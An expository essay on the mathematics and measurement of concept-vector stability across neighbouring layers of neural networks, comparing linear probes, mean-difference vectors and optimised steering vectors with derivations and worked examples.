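# Stability of concept-vector extraction methods across neighbouring layers of neural networks

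## What a concept vector is and what it means for one to be stable

A concept vector is a direction inside a neural network that represents something a person would recognise, such as gender, stripes or deception. A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If activations for inputs about women tend to lie in one region and activations for inputs about men in another, the direction from one region to the other is a candidate vector for gender. Researchers compute such directions in several ways. Different methods can give different directions from the same data, and so can a single method applied to two neighbouring layers.

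Engineers use classifiers trained on activations as safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describe. Researchers also steer models by adding concept vectors to activations. Both practices usually use a vector from one layer. If the next layer would have given a different vector, the choice of layer partly determines what the monitor catches and what the steering changes.

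### Gender in two short sentences

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI, gave the language model GPT-J two openings to continue: "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability of "pink" depends on which opening it received. GPT-J has 28 layers, and at each layer it has one activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word).

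Both sentences end in "is", so the activations at that word differ only because the network has carried information forward from "her" or "his".

GPT-J is a transformer, like most current language models. Each layer of a transformer computes something from the activation it receives and adds the result to that activation, so the activation after layer 10 is the activation after layer 9 plus the result from layer 10. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It starts as the list of numbers that represents the token itself, and information added to it stays there unless a later layer removes it.

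The two sentences form a contrastive pair, meaning they differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. Gender suits the technique because swapping one pronoun is enough, but other concepts are harder. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) used pairs for 17 concepts, and human raters judged that the pairs for most concepts contrasted a sentence expressing the concept with one lacking it. The pairs for "moral valence" did not, because the sentences meant to be morally neutral were morally bad. A vector from those pairs is a usable direction that separates good from bad, but it does not mark whether a sentence has moral content.

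Given a candidate direction, one can split any activation into the part along it and the rest. Fabien's test of a gender vector adds the part along the vector from the "her" sentence to the rest of the activation from the "his" sentence, then runs the remaining layers on the sum. If the vector carries all the gender information that those layers use, the probability of "pink" should match its value for the unaltered "her" sentence. Fabien scores that outcome as 1, and scores 0 if the probability stays at its value for the "his" sentence. Fabien points out that a direction can still score 1 if it carries other information besides gender.

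### Three ways to extract the vector

A linear probe is a simple classifier. The researcher collects activations from many "her" sentences and many "his" sentences and trains the probe to tell them apart using a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. The weights form a vector at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, which serves as the concept vector. Training doesn't take into account what the network does next, so a probe may detect a correlation that the network does not use, as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) warn in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*. In Fabien's experiments on GPT-J, ordinary probes for gender mostly failed the swapping test.

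The mean-difference direction is the difference between the average activation of the "her" sentences and that of the "his" sentences, so it needs no training. Henry computed it separately at every layer, with about 250 pairs per concept, in 29 language models. The same examples always give the same vector. The weakness of this method is that the vector includes every systematic difference between the two groups. If the "her" sentences happen to be longer, for example, the vector partly measures length.

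A gradient-optimised vector depends partly on the layers after the one where it is inserted, whereas a probe or a mean difference depends only on the activations at one layer. The researcher starts with some vector, inserts it at the chosen layer, runs the later layers, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the vector slightly to reduce the gap. These steps are repeated many times. Fabien's version, Causal Direction Extraction, searches for the direction with which the swap between paired sentences works best. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a vector that, when added to the activations, makes the model likely to produce a chosen text, in this case a statement that it had noticed a hint planted in the question.

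### The TCAV score

The best-known example of naming a direction after a concept and then testing it comes from work on image classifiers. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained linear classifiers on the activations at one layer to separate, for example, photographs of striped things from random photographs. They called the resulting vector a concept activation vector (CAV), then tested whether the network's output for a class such as "zebra" responds to it.

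Write $f_l(x)$ for the activation that image $x$ produces at layer $l$, $h_{l,k}$ for the function that the remaining layers compute from that activation to the output for class $k$, and $v_C^l$ for the vector of concept $C$ at that layer. The sensitivity of the class to the concept, for one image, is the rate at which the output rises as the activation moves a tiny step along the vector:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l$$

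The TCAV score (the letters stand for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images, $X_k$, for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\left[\, S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0 \,\right]$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of images in the class, and the term inside the sum is 1 for an image with positive sensitivity and 0 otherwise. If a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra output for 83 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.83, regardless of how large each rise is.

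Kim and colleagues noticed that a classifier will produce some vector even from two sets of random images. To guard against this, they trained the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against a different batch of random images, and accepted a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This tested the stability of the score, not the vector. Two training runs could produce the same score from vectors that point in noticeably different directions, as long as moving along either vector raises the zebra output for the same images.

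### Four questions in one word

A vector can be stable in one sense and unstable in another, and four senses matter here.

*Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) tests whether extracting a sentiment vector from new examples gives the same vector, using pairs of messages in which the writer is either pleased or annoyed. For one small model reading Yoruba, mean-difference vectors from separate sets of topics barely resembled each other, yet a probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of unseen messages correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Decent classification therefore does not guarantee a reproducible direction. A reproducible direction can also represent the wrong concept. In another model, the vector at one layer hardly changed from one set of topics to another, but it was almost exactly the direction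 that separates long messages from short ones.

A new random start can change the result of a method that searches step by step, but not the mean difference, which has no starting point. RLACE, for example, searches for the direction whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to separate the two groups. Fabien reports that repeated runs of RLACE gave different results, while Causal Direction Extraction was much more consistent.

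One test of stability is whether another method gives the same vector, but two vectors can point in different directions and still have similar effects. Nguyen and colleagues compared optimised vectors with mean-difference vectors at the same layer of the same model and found them almost exactly perpendicular in all three models they tried. The steering effects were of similar size, although only the largest model responded to steering reliably. Whether this counts as instability depends on whether the vector is supposed to describe the network or to change its behaviour.

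A concept vector can also be stable across layers, meaning that the next layer gives nearly the same vector. Researchers often don't test this, because they use only one layer. According to Henry, they commonly take the vector from the final layer, from the layer where the two groups separate best, or from a fixed depth past the middle. Nguyen and colleagues chose the layer at which a probe scored highest and used it for all four of their extraction methods. Fabien found that gender directions from different layers of GPT-J can have little in common and seem to change gradually with depth. Small changes can add up to a large one. Two directions 18 degrees apart look nearly identical, but five such turns in the same plane add up to a right angle.

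In an experiment, these sources of variation occur together. Suppose a researcher uses fifty sentences to train a gender probe at layer 9 and another at layer 10, and the two vectors differ. The network may represent gender differently at the two layers, but fifty sentences may also have been too few to determine either vector reliably, or the two training runs may have ended at different solutions. To attribute the difference to the layer, the researcher has to know how much two vectors trained separately at the same layer would differ.

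### How to read a cosine

The usual measure of agreement is the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

where the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up, and the denominator divides out their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In two dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.71, so random pairs often look aligned. In the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J it is 1/64, or 0.016, so almost every random pair is close to perpendicular. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05 as more than chance.

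A cosine well above chance is strong evidence that two vectors have something in common, but it isn't evidence that they are the same. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above the mean for random directions, yet the two vectors are still about 73 degrees apart.

The other end of the scale needs a correction too, because two estimates of the very same direction do not reach 1. Each estimate comes from a limited set of examples and contains some accident of those examples. Let the true direction have length $s$ and let the accidental part of each estimate have length $n$. In a space of thousands of dimensions the accidents of two separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true direction, so the cosine between the estimates comes out near

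$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}$$

With noise as long as the signal, two honest estimates of one direction have a cosine of only 0.5.

The noise floor is this cosine, measured and not assumed. One splits the examples into two halves that share nothing, extracts a vector from each half at the same layer, and compares them. Two layers differ demonstrably only if the similarity between their vectors falls below the floor. (The name suits the use, but the quantity is equally a ceiling on the agreement one can expect, and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) calls it that.)

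Floors vary widely between models. Henry measured values close to 0.97 in seven language models, which on the simple picture above means noise about 18% as long as the signal, but only 0.76 in an eighth, gemma-2-2b. A cosine of 0.8 between two layers would therefore suggest a real change in the first seven models, but could be due to noise alone in gemma-2-2b. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion in a speech model, the "angry" direction from one half of the speakers had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from the other half, and 0.60 with the direction for surprise. Because these values are so close, the 0.60 is not clear evidence that the model distinguishes the two emotions.

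A floor understates how well vectors from the full set would agree, because each half contains only half the data. If noise behaves as in the formula, a floor of $r$ corresponds to $2r/(1+r)$ for the full set, which turns 0.65 into 0.79. Said and colleagues use this correction but caution that its assumptions need not hold for activations. A floor is also specific to the layer where it was measured. Henry's floor comes from the layer where each concept separates best, and it may well be lower at an early layer where the groups barely separate.

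The third problem is that the two halves share no examples, while a comparison of two layers normally uses the same examples at both. Any chance features of those examples then affect both vectors and make them look more alike. In the speech study, roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from the speakers' shared voices. Some of the agreement between neighbouring layers could likewise come from shared examples, and this can't be detected with a floor built from separate halves.

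### Why only some networks allow the comparison

In a transformer, the cosine between concept vectors from two layers is meaningful because of the residual stream. Each layer adds to the same list of 4,096 numbers, so the seventeenth entry after layer 10 is the seventeenth entry after layer 9 plus whatever layer 10 added. If layer 10 added nothing, a vector extracted after it would be identical to the one extracted before it. The coordinates are arbitrary, as Elhage and colleagues note, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. But rotating both vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so the cosine stays the same.

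Layers do not share such a common space in convolutional networks, the image classifiers for which Kim and colleagues devised their method. A layer's activation is a grid of positions with several channels at each position, which Kim and colleagues flatten into one long list. Successive stages usually have coarser grids and more channels. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, one stage ends with 28 × 28 positions and 512 channels, about 401,000 numbers, and the next ends with 14 × 14 positions and 1,024 channels, about 201,000. The cosine between lists of different lengths is undefined. Even where the lengths match, the comparison is less justified than in a transformer, because ResNets apply a non-linear function to the running sum itself.

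One can compare concept vectors from different layers by their effects. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) defines two such vectors as consistent if, for every input, adding the earlier vector at its layer and running the network forward gives the same activation at the later layer as adding the later vector there directly. A looser test compares only effects on the output, for instance by checking whether the TCAV scores from the two layers agree on the direction of the concept's effect. Tests of effect also work in transformers, where they can disagree with cosine similarity because a later layer may respond in the same way to two directions that are far from parallel.

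## What the mathematics says about probes and mean differences

Linear probes and mean differences both start from the class averages at one layer, $m_+$ for the examples with the concept and $m_-$ for those without it. The mean-difference direction is

$$d = m_+ - m_-$$

In work on image classifiers, the same vector has other names. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call it the pattern-based CAV and prove that regressing each entry of the activation on a yes/no concept label gives exactly this difference. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, list a variant called FastCAV, which subtracts the average of all examples, rather than $m_-$, from $m_+$. The result is $d$ times the share of negative examples, so only the length changes (own derivation).

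A probe also takes into account how widely the examples scatter around their class averages. The within-class covariance $S$ is a matrix that describes this scatter: its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells show which entries vary together. The oldest linear probe, Fisher's linear discriminant, has the weight vector

$$w = S^{-1} d$$

If $S$ is diagonal, the discriminant divides each entry of $d$ by that entry's variance. An entry in which the classes differ slightly but very consistently can therefore get a large weight. The discriminant is the mean-difference classifier applied to data rescaled to have equal scatter in all directions (Carmichael and Marron, 2017, *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*).

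With fewer examples than dimensions, $S$ has no inverse. Take 250 contrastive pairs in GPT-J's 4,096 dimensions. Five hundred activations can vary around two class averages in at most 498 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 3,598. The usual repair adds a constant $k$ to every variance:

$$w_k = (S + kI)^{-1} d$$

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty $k$ on the squared length of the weights, gives the same direction when it predicts 0/1 labels with a free intercept (own derivation). If $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, the total covariance is $S + \pi(1-\pi)dd^\top$, and the ridge solution satisfies

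$$\left(S + \pi(1-\pi)\,dd^\top + kI\right) w = \pi(1-\pi)\,d$$

The term $dd^\top w$ is a number times $d$. Moving it to the right-hand side leaves $(S+kI)w$ equal to a multiple of $d$.

Along a direction with within-class variance $s$, the ridge form divides the mean difference by $s + k$, where $k$ is a constant. The probe therefore behaves like the discriminant where $s$ is much larger than $k$, and like the mean difference where $s$ is much smaller, because it divides by nearly $k$ in all those directions.

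When examples are few and $k$ is close to zero, the directions of zero variance dominate the probe, because it divides by a number close to zero there. The probe then points almost entirely along the part of $d$ that lies in those 3,598 directions, and along it every example of a class gets the same score (own derivation). Carmichael and Marron call this complete data piling. They note that for data in general position it is possible whenever the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one, and that infinitely many directions achieve it. The zero variances in the GPT-J case come from having only 500 sentences, so a weakly penalised probe relies most on the directions for which the sentences give the least information about scatter.

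### One minimum, or none at a finite distance

Most probes in current use are logistic regressions or support vector machines (SVMs). Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, treat logistic regression with an L2 penalty, meaning a penalty on the squared length of the weights, as the default way to compute a CAV. For examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i = \pm 1$ it minimises

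$$J(w,b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w\cdot x_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

over the weights $w$ and the intercept $b$. The first term is small when the probe scores every example firmly on the correct side, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This function has exactly one minimum. To see why, move from any point $(w,b)$ in any direction $(u,c)$ and compute the curvature:

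$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)(u\cdot x_i + c)^2 + \lambda\|u\|^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the concept that the probe assigns to example $i$. If $u$ is not zero, the second term is positive. If $u$ is zero, then $c$ is nonzero and the first term is a positive multiple of $c^2$. The function therefore curves upwards at every point in every direction, so it has at most one minimum. As long as both classes have examples, it also grows without limit in every direction, so a minimum exists. Wenkmann and Garreau also work with a unique optimum.

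So a penalised logistic probe has no bad local optima. Two training runs on the same activations, with the same penalty, end at the same vector from any random start if both run to convergence. When converged probes from neighbouring layers differ, the cause has to be the activations, the choice of examples or the settings. Reports of sensitivity to the random seed need reading with this in mind. In the toy experiments of Pahde and colleagues, an SVM's direction changes with the seed, but each seed there draws a new set of points, so the experiment measures sampling variation. (Wenkmann and Garreau prove that this variation shrinks roughly as one over the number of random examples.)

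Without the penalty, this guarantee fails in the typical case for language models. Suppose a researcher looks for weights that give every example a score of exactly +1 or −1, matching its label. With 500 examples and 4,096 dimensions, this gives 500 equations in 4,097 unknowns, one for each dimension plus the intercept. These equations have a solution unless the activations are linearly dependent in some special way. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses the same argument to show that a linear classifier can almost always separate the training data when dimensions far outnumber examples. The argument works for any labels, even random ones, so perfect training accuracy is no evidence that the network represents the concept.

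Once some $w$ separates the classes, doubling $w$ and $b$ puts every example further on its correct side and lowers the unpenalised loss. Doubling again lowers it more, and no finite vector is ever the best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this case. After $t$ steps, for almost every dataset,

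$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded and $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin vector, the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. The length of $w(t)$ grows forever while its direction approaches that of $\hat{w}$. The starting point and the step size make no difference to the limit, provided the steps are small enough to converge.

Convergence is slow, however. The loss falls as $1/t$, but the distance between the two directions falls only as $1/\log t$. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million. Any real training run stops long before the limit, at a vector that still depends on $\rho(t)$ and therefore on the details of the run.

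If gradient descent starts from zero with equally large classes, every example initially has probability one half, so the first step is a multiple of the mean difference $d$ (own derivation). An unpenalised probe therefore starts in the direction of the mean difference and moves towards the maximum-margin vector, and limiting the number of steps has some of the effect of a penalty. If a researcher stops training at different points on this path at two neighbouring layers, the vectors can differ for that reason alone.

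Stopping a probe's training when its held-out loss is lowest is a common rule, and it is likely to end training early, at a point that depends on the layer. Soudry and colleagues show that held-out loss rises as the weights grow if the maximum-margin vector misclassifies at least one held-out example. In an image classifier they trained, held-out loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, although the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

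The direction a probe reaches also depends on the optimiser. In one of their small examples, Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million passes. For the related method Adagrad, they cite later work in which the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. A small L2 penalty avoids these problems by restoring the single minimum, and they note an earlier proof that the direction of this minimum approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. Carmichael and Marron add that the maximum-margin vector depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, so replacing a few of those can change its direction.

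### A strong penalty turns the probe into the mean difference

For SVMs, Carmichael and Marron prove what happens at the opposite extreme. An SVM has a parameter $C$ that sets the price of errors, so a small $C$ amounts to a strong penalty. If the classes are equally large and

$$C < \frac{2}{n R^2}$$

where $n$ is the size of each class and $R$ is the largest distance between an example of one class and an example of the other, the SVM's weight vector points exactly along the mean difference. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) contains a short explanation of a similar result. An SVM charges an example for every unit by which its score falls short of 1, and charges nothing beyond that. If the penalty keeps the weight vector very short, all scores stay below 1, every example counts equally, and the best short vector is the one along the sum of the positive examples minus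 the sum of the negative ones.

When the classes differ in size, the SVM's limit is what Carmichael and Marron call a cropped mean difference. It averages every example of the smaller class but omits or down-weights some examples of the larger one.

Logistic regression reaches the plain mean difference even with unequal classes, if the intercept is free (own derivation). Let $t_i$ be 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the others. At the minimum of $J$, both derivatives are zero:

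$$\lambda w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (t_i - p_i)\,x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} (t_i - p_i) = 0$$

As $\lambda$ grows, $w$ shrinks towards zero and all the probabilities $p_i$ approach a single value. The second equation forces that value to equal $\pi$, the share of positive examples. Substituting it into the first equation gives

$$\lambda w \to \pi(1-\pi)\,(m_+ - m_-)$$

This works only if the intercept is not penalised. Some implementations add the intercept by appending a constant 1 to every activation, which penalises it along with the weights, as Soudry and colleagues point out for the maximum-margin case. A strong penalty then pushes the intercept to zero and every $p_i$ to one half. With three quarters of the examples positive, the limit is proportional to $d$ plus the midpoint of the two class averages (own derivation). If the data lie far from the origin, the probe points mostly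 from the origin to the data rather than from one class to the other.

Standardising the features, a routine step before training a probe, also changes the limit. It divides each entry of the activation by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$, so a strongly penalised probe converges to the mean difference of the rescaled data, with entries $d_j/\sigma_j$. Getting the same scores from the original activations requires dividing each of the probe's entries by $\sigma_j$ again, which gives $d_j/\sigma_j^2$, the discriminant with all correlations between entries ignored. More generally, Carmichael and Marron point out that their results connect an SVM to the mean difference of the data it is trained on, so transforming the data first produces a different classifier in the limit.

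Overall scale is a problem that is easier to overlook. The threshold for $C$ contains $R^2$, so doubling all activations makes the penalty at a given $C$ four times weaker. A researcher who uses one setting at every layer therefore applies a different effective penalty wherever the activations differ in size. Suppose that $S$ has variances 1 and 0.01, that $d = (1, 0.1)$, and that the next layer doubles every activation. The mean difference and the discriminant keep their directions. But the cosine between ridge probes with $k = 1$ at the two layers is 0.97, and it drops to 0.38 if the next layer multiplies activations by ten instead (own calculation). Dividing each layer's activations by a single number, such as their typical length, removes this effect without changing any angle within a layer.

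Researchers who tune the penalty for accuracy may never see the strong-penalty limit. Carmichael and Marron prove that with classes of unequal size and a sufficiently small $C$, an SVM assigns every training example to the larger class. The intercept alone causes this failure, and the direction is still reasonable, but a search for the most accurate setting will reject that value of $C$.

### Two layers with a small reversal

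A calculation in two dimensions shows how differently the methods can respond to the same change between layers (own example). Let the within-class scatter be the same at two neighbouring layers, with variance 1 in the first entry, variance 0.01 in the second and no correlation:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The mean difference is $(1, 0.1)$ at one layer and $(1, -0.1)$ at the next. The accuracies below assume normally distributed classes of equal size, a threshold halfway between the class means, and a midpoint that is the same at both layers.

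| Vector | First layer | Next layer | Cosine between layers | Accuracy at its own layer | Accuracy of the first layer's vector at the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | 69% | 69% |
| Ridge, $k = 1$ | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.50, −0.10) | 0.92 | 69% | 69% |
| Ridge, $k = 0.1$ | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.91, −0.91) | 0 | 71% | 67% |
| Discriminant | (1, 10) | (1, −10) | −0.98 | 76% | 50% |

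The probe is the less stable of the two methods. Reversing one small entry turns the mean difference by 11 degrees and the discriminant by 169 degrees. Where a probe falls between these extremes depends on the penalty, and in this example changing $k$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the cosine from 0.92 to zero. Two research groups could study the same network with the same sentences and disagree about its stability because their software has different default penalties.

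The probe responds to a real change that the mean difference barely reflects. The classes differ by one standard deviation in both the first entry (a difference of 1 with a standard deviation of 1) and the second (0.1 with 0.1), so the two entries are equally useful for telling the classes apart, and the second has switched sign. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation if there are many examples. With 50 per class, the standard error of the second entry of $d$ is 0.02, and the entry moved by 0.2. A safety monitor that used the first layer's discriminant on activations from the next layer would fall from 76% accuracy to chance.

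The cosine of −0.98 overstates the change, though. A probe that had truly reversed would be wrong 76% of the time at the next layer, not 50%. The first entry still works as before, but the cosine barely reflects it, because its weight is only a tenth of the other. One can instead compare the scores that the two probes give to the same activations. Within a class, the correlation between those scores is

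$$\frac{w_1^\top S\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top S\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top S\, w_2}}$$

and for the two discriminants it is exactly zero, which fits a situation in which half of the evidence has kept its sign and half has changed it. It seems sensible to report this correlation next to the cosine whenever the vectors come from probes.

Standardising the activations changes the cosine again in this example. A strongly penalised probe on standardised activations has weights $(1, 1)$ at the first layer and $(1, -1)$ at the next, with a cosine of 0. Converted back to the original coordinates, the weights become $(1, 10)$ and $(1, -10)$, with a cosine of −0.98. A strong penalty without standardising gives a cosine of 0.98. A cosine between probes from two layers is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the penalty, the scaling and the coordinates.

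### How far one layer can turn a mean difference

In a transformer, the mean difference cannot change arbitrarily from one layer to the next. Because of the residual stream, $h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + g(x)$ for every input $x$, where $h_l(x)$ is the activation after layer $l$ and $g(x)$ is what the next layer adds. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

$$d_{l+1} = d_l + d_g$$

where $d_g$ is the mean difference of what the layer writes (own derivation). The identity is exact. It holds however complicated the layer's computation is, as long as the researcher uses the same examples and the same token position at both layers.

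If the existing difference has length 10 and the layer writes a perpendicular difference of length 3, the cosine between the old and new vectors is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 3^2}} \approx 0.96$$

This is close to the worst case. If the write is $r$ times as long as the existing difference, with $r < 1$, the angle between the mean differences before and after the write is at most $\arcsin r$. For $r = 0.3$, that is 17.5 degrees, or a cosine of 0.95. A single layer can reverse the mean difference only if its write is longer than the existing difference.

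Successive turns of this kind get smaller as the vector grows. If ten layers in a row each add a difference of length 3, perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between neighbours rises from 0.96 at the start to 0.98 at the end, but the cosine between the first and last vectors is 0.73.

The same identity shows that using the same examples at neighbouring layers can produce a high cosine between their vectors, even when the network represents no concept. Suppose a researcher assigns sentences to two groups by tossing a coin. The residual stream carries the accidental difference between the group averages to the next layer. If the next layer adds an accidental difference that is perpendicular to the first and 0.3 times as long, the cosine is again 0.96. Repeating the comparison with shuffled labels would show how much similarity arises in this way. The researcher could also compute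 the first layer's vector from one half of the examples and the next layer's vector from the other half, so that the two vectors don't share the same accidental difference.

Probes have no comparable limit, because the scatter changes along with the averages. The within-class covariance at the next layer is

$$S_{l+1} = S_l + S_g + K + K^\top$$

where $S_g$ is the within-class covariance of what the layer writes and $K$ is the within-class covariance between the incoming stream and the write. A layer may write information about grammar or topic that has nothing to do with the concept, and $S$ will still change. In the two-dimensional example, keep the mean difference at $(1, 0.1)$ but let the next layer raise the variance of the second entry from 0.01 to 1. The mean difference has a cosine of 1 between the layers. The discriminant goes from $(1, 10)$ to $(1, 0.1)$, a cosine of 0.20, and the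 old weights reach 54% accuracy at the next layer where retrained ones reach 69%. The network's average response to the concept hasn't changed at all, yet a monitor would need new weights.

### Patterns and filters

The two kinds of vector obey different rules when a layer transforms the activations, and for a linear layer one can write the rules down. Let the layer compute $h' = Mh + c$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant vector. The averages become $Mm_+ + c$ and $Mm_- + c$, and the within-class covariance becomes $MSM^\top$. It follows (own derivation) that

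$$d' = Md$$

$$w' = (MSM^\top)^{-1} M d = (M^{-1})^\top S^{-1} d = (M^{-1})^\top w$$

When an invertible matrix $M$ transforms activations $h$ into $Mh$, the mean difference transforms in the same way. Discriminant weights $w$ transform by the inverse transpose of $M$, and the new weights $w'$ give the same scores, since $w' \cdot Mh = w \cdot h$. The two rules coincide only if $M$ is a rotation or a reflection.

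Suppose $S$ is the identity matrix and $d = (1,1)$, so that the mean difference and the discriminant are both $(1,1)$. A layer that doubles the first entry and halves the second leaves the classes as separable as before, but it turns the mean difference into $(2, 0.5)$ and the discriminant into $(0.5, 2)$. Each new vector has a cosine of 0.86 with the original, so the two methods look equally stable across the layers, even though the cosine between them has fallen from 1 to 0.47.

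Pahde and colleagues prove the simplest case, in which a layer multiplies one entry by $\gamma$. This multiplies the mean difference in that entry by $\gamma$ and divides the corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression by $\gamma$. They describe the mean difference as invariant under scaling, but by their own formula it scales with the data. Their argument for logistic regression extends to any invertible $M$, provided a finite minimum exists. Penalised probes follow neither rule in general, because the penalty depends on the length of the weights in the layer's coordinates.

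These rules hold at best approximately for small changes in one activation, because transformer layers are not linear and attention mixes in information from other tokens. Under this approximation, a layer that adds $Jh$ to the stream, with $J$ small, has $M = I + J$. The mean difference changes by $Jd$ and the discriminant by about $-J^\top w$ (own derivation). If $J$ is symmetric and $S$ is the identity, the two vectors turn by similar amounts in opposite directions.

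The distinction is older in brain imaging, where the activations are sensor readings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call a vector that describes how a signal appears in the measurements a "pattern", and a vector that extracts the signal from them a "filter". A mean difference is a pattern, and a probe's weights are a filter. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. The pattern is $(1, 0)$ because only the first sensor contains the signal. The best filter is $(1, -1)$ because subtracting the second sensor's reading removes the heartbeat. Interpreting the filter as a map of the signal would therefore lead to the false conclusion that the second sensor contains it.

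Filter weights can be largest where there is no signal. In a second example, two classes differ only in the first sensor, but the noise in the two sensors is correlated. The discriminant is proportional to $(1, 2)$, so it puts twice as much weight on the uninformative sensor. Its score still correlates better with the class label than the first sensor alone does (0.92 against 0.83).

Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for converting a filter into a pattern. The pattern for a single filter $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the total covariance of the data. For the discriminant, this gives $\Sigma S^{-1}d$, which is an exact multiple of the mean difference $d$ (own derivation). A researcher who already has probes at two layers can therefore convert both and compare the patterns, which separates changes in how the network represents the concept from changes in the surrounding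 noise.

They tested stability in a simulation with 64 sensors and 100 datasets. The signal's true pattern stayed the same, while the noise had a new random covariance in each dataset. Filters from unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L2 penalty raised this to 0.76, as one would expect if the penalty pulls the probe towards the mean difference. Estimated patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern and varied much less between datasets. The simulation resembles two layers that represent a concept in the same way amid different unrelated activity. Some of the filters' variation was therefore the correct response to new noise, and the authors attribute the instability to this change in noise.

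Pahde and colleagues compared mean differences with SVM weights in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts into images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and computed vectors at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16. On all three controlled datasets, mean differences had a higher cosine with the true concept direction than SVM weights did at every layer, while SVM weights separated the classes better. Rescaling the features improved the SVM's alignment, but mean differences remained better aligned.

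The definition of the true direction explains some of this result. Pahde and colleagues used pairs of images with and without the inserted concept, and averaged the cosine between each candidate vector and the directions from those pairs. If the direction for a pair is the change in activation, the vector with the highest possible average is the sum of those changes after scaling each to length 1 (own derivation), which is very nearly a mean difference. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) proposes this same sum for extracting concept vectors from language models. So the experiment shows that mean differences are better at recovering the average effect of inserting a concept, which is the right standard for steering, but it doesn't show that SVM weights are poor at the classification they were trained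 for.

Filters can also correct a mean difference that mixes sentence length with gender. Suppose the first entry of an activation encodes gender and the second encodes length, with mean difference $d = (1, 1)$ and within-class variances of 0.1 and 10. The mean difference lies halfway between the gender and length axes, with a cosine of 0.71 to each. The discriminant is $(10, 0.1)$, which points almost entirely along the gender axis (own example). This works only because length varies widely within the groups. If all the "her" sentences had one length and all the "his" sentences another, the discriminant would weight length even more heavily than the mean difference does.

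Language models have a version of the same duality at their output. The model scores each possible next word by multiplying the final activation with a vector for that word, called its unembedding, so unembeddings act as filters. Nguyen and Leng describe earlier work by Park and colleagues, who looked for a direction to add to the activation that would change one concept in the output without affecting unrelated concepts. They took the difference between two unembeddings, such as those of "king" and "queen", and multiplied it by the inverse covariance of all the unembeddings. The direction that reads a concept from the activation therefore generally differs from the direction that changes it, even at a single layer.

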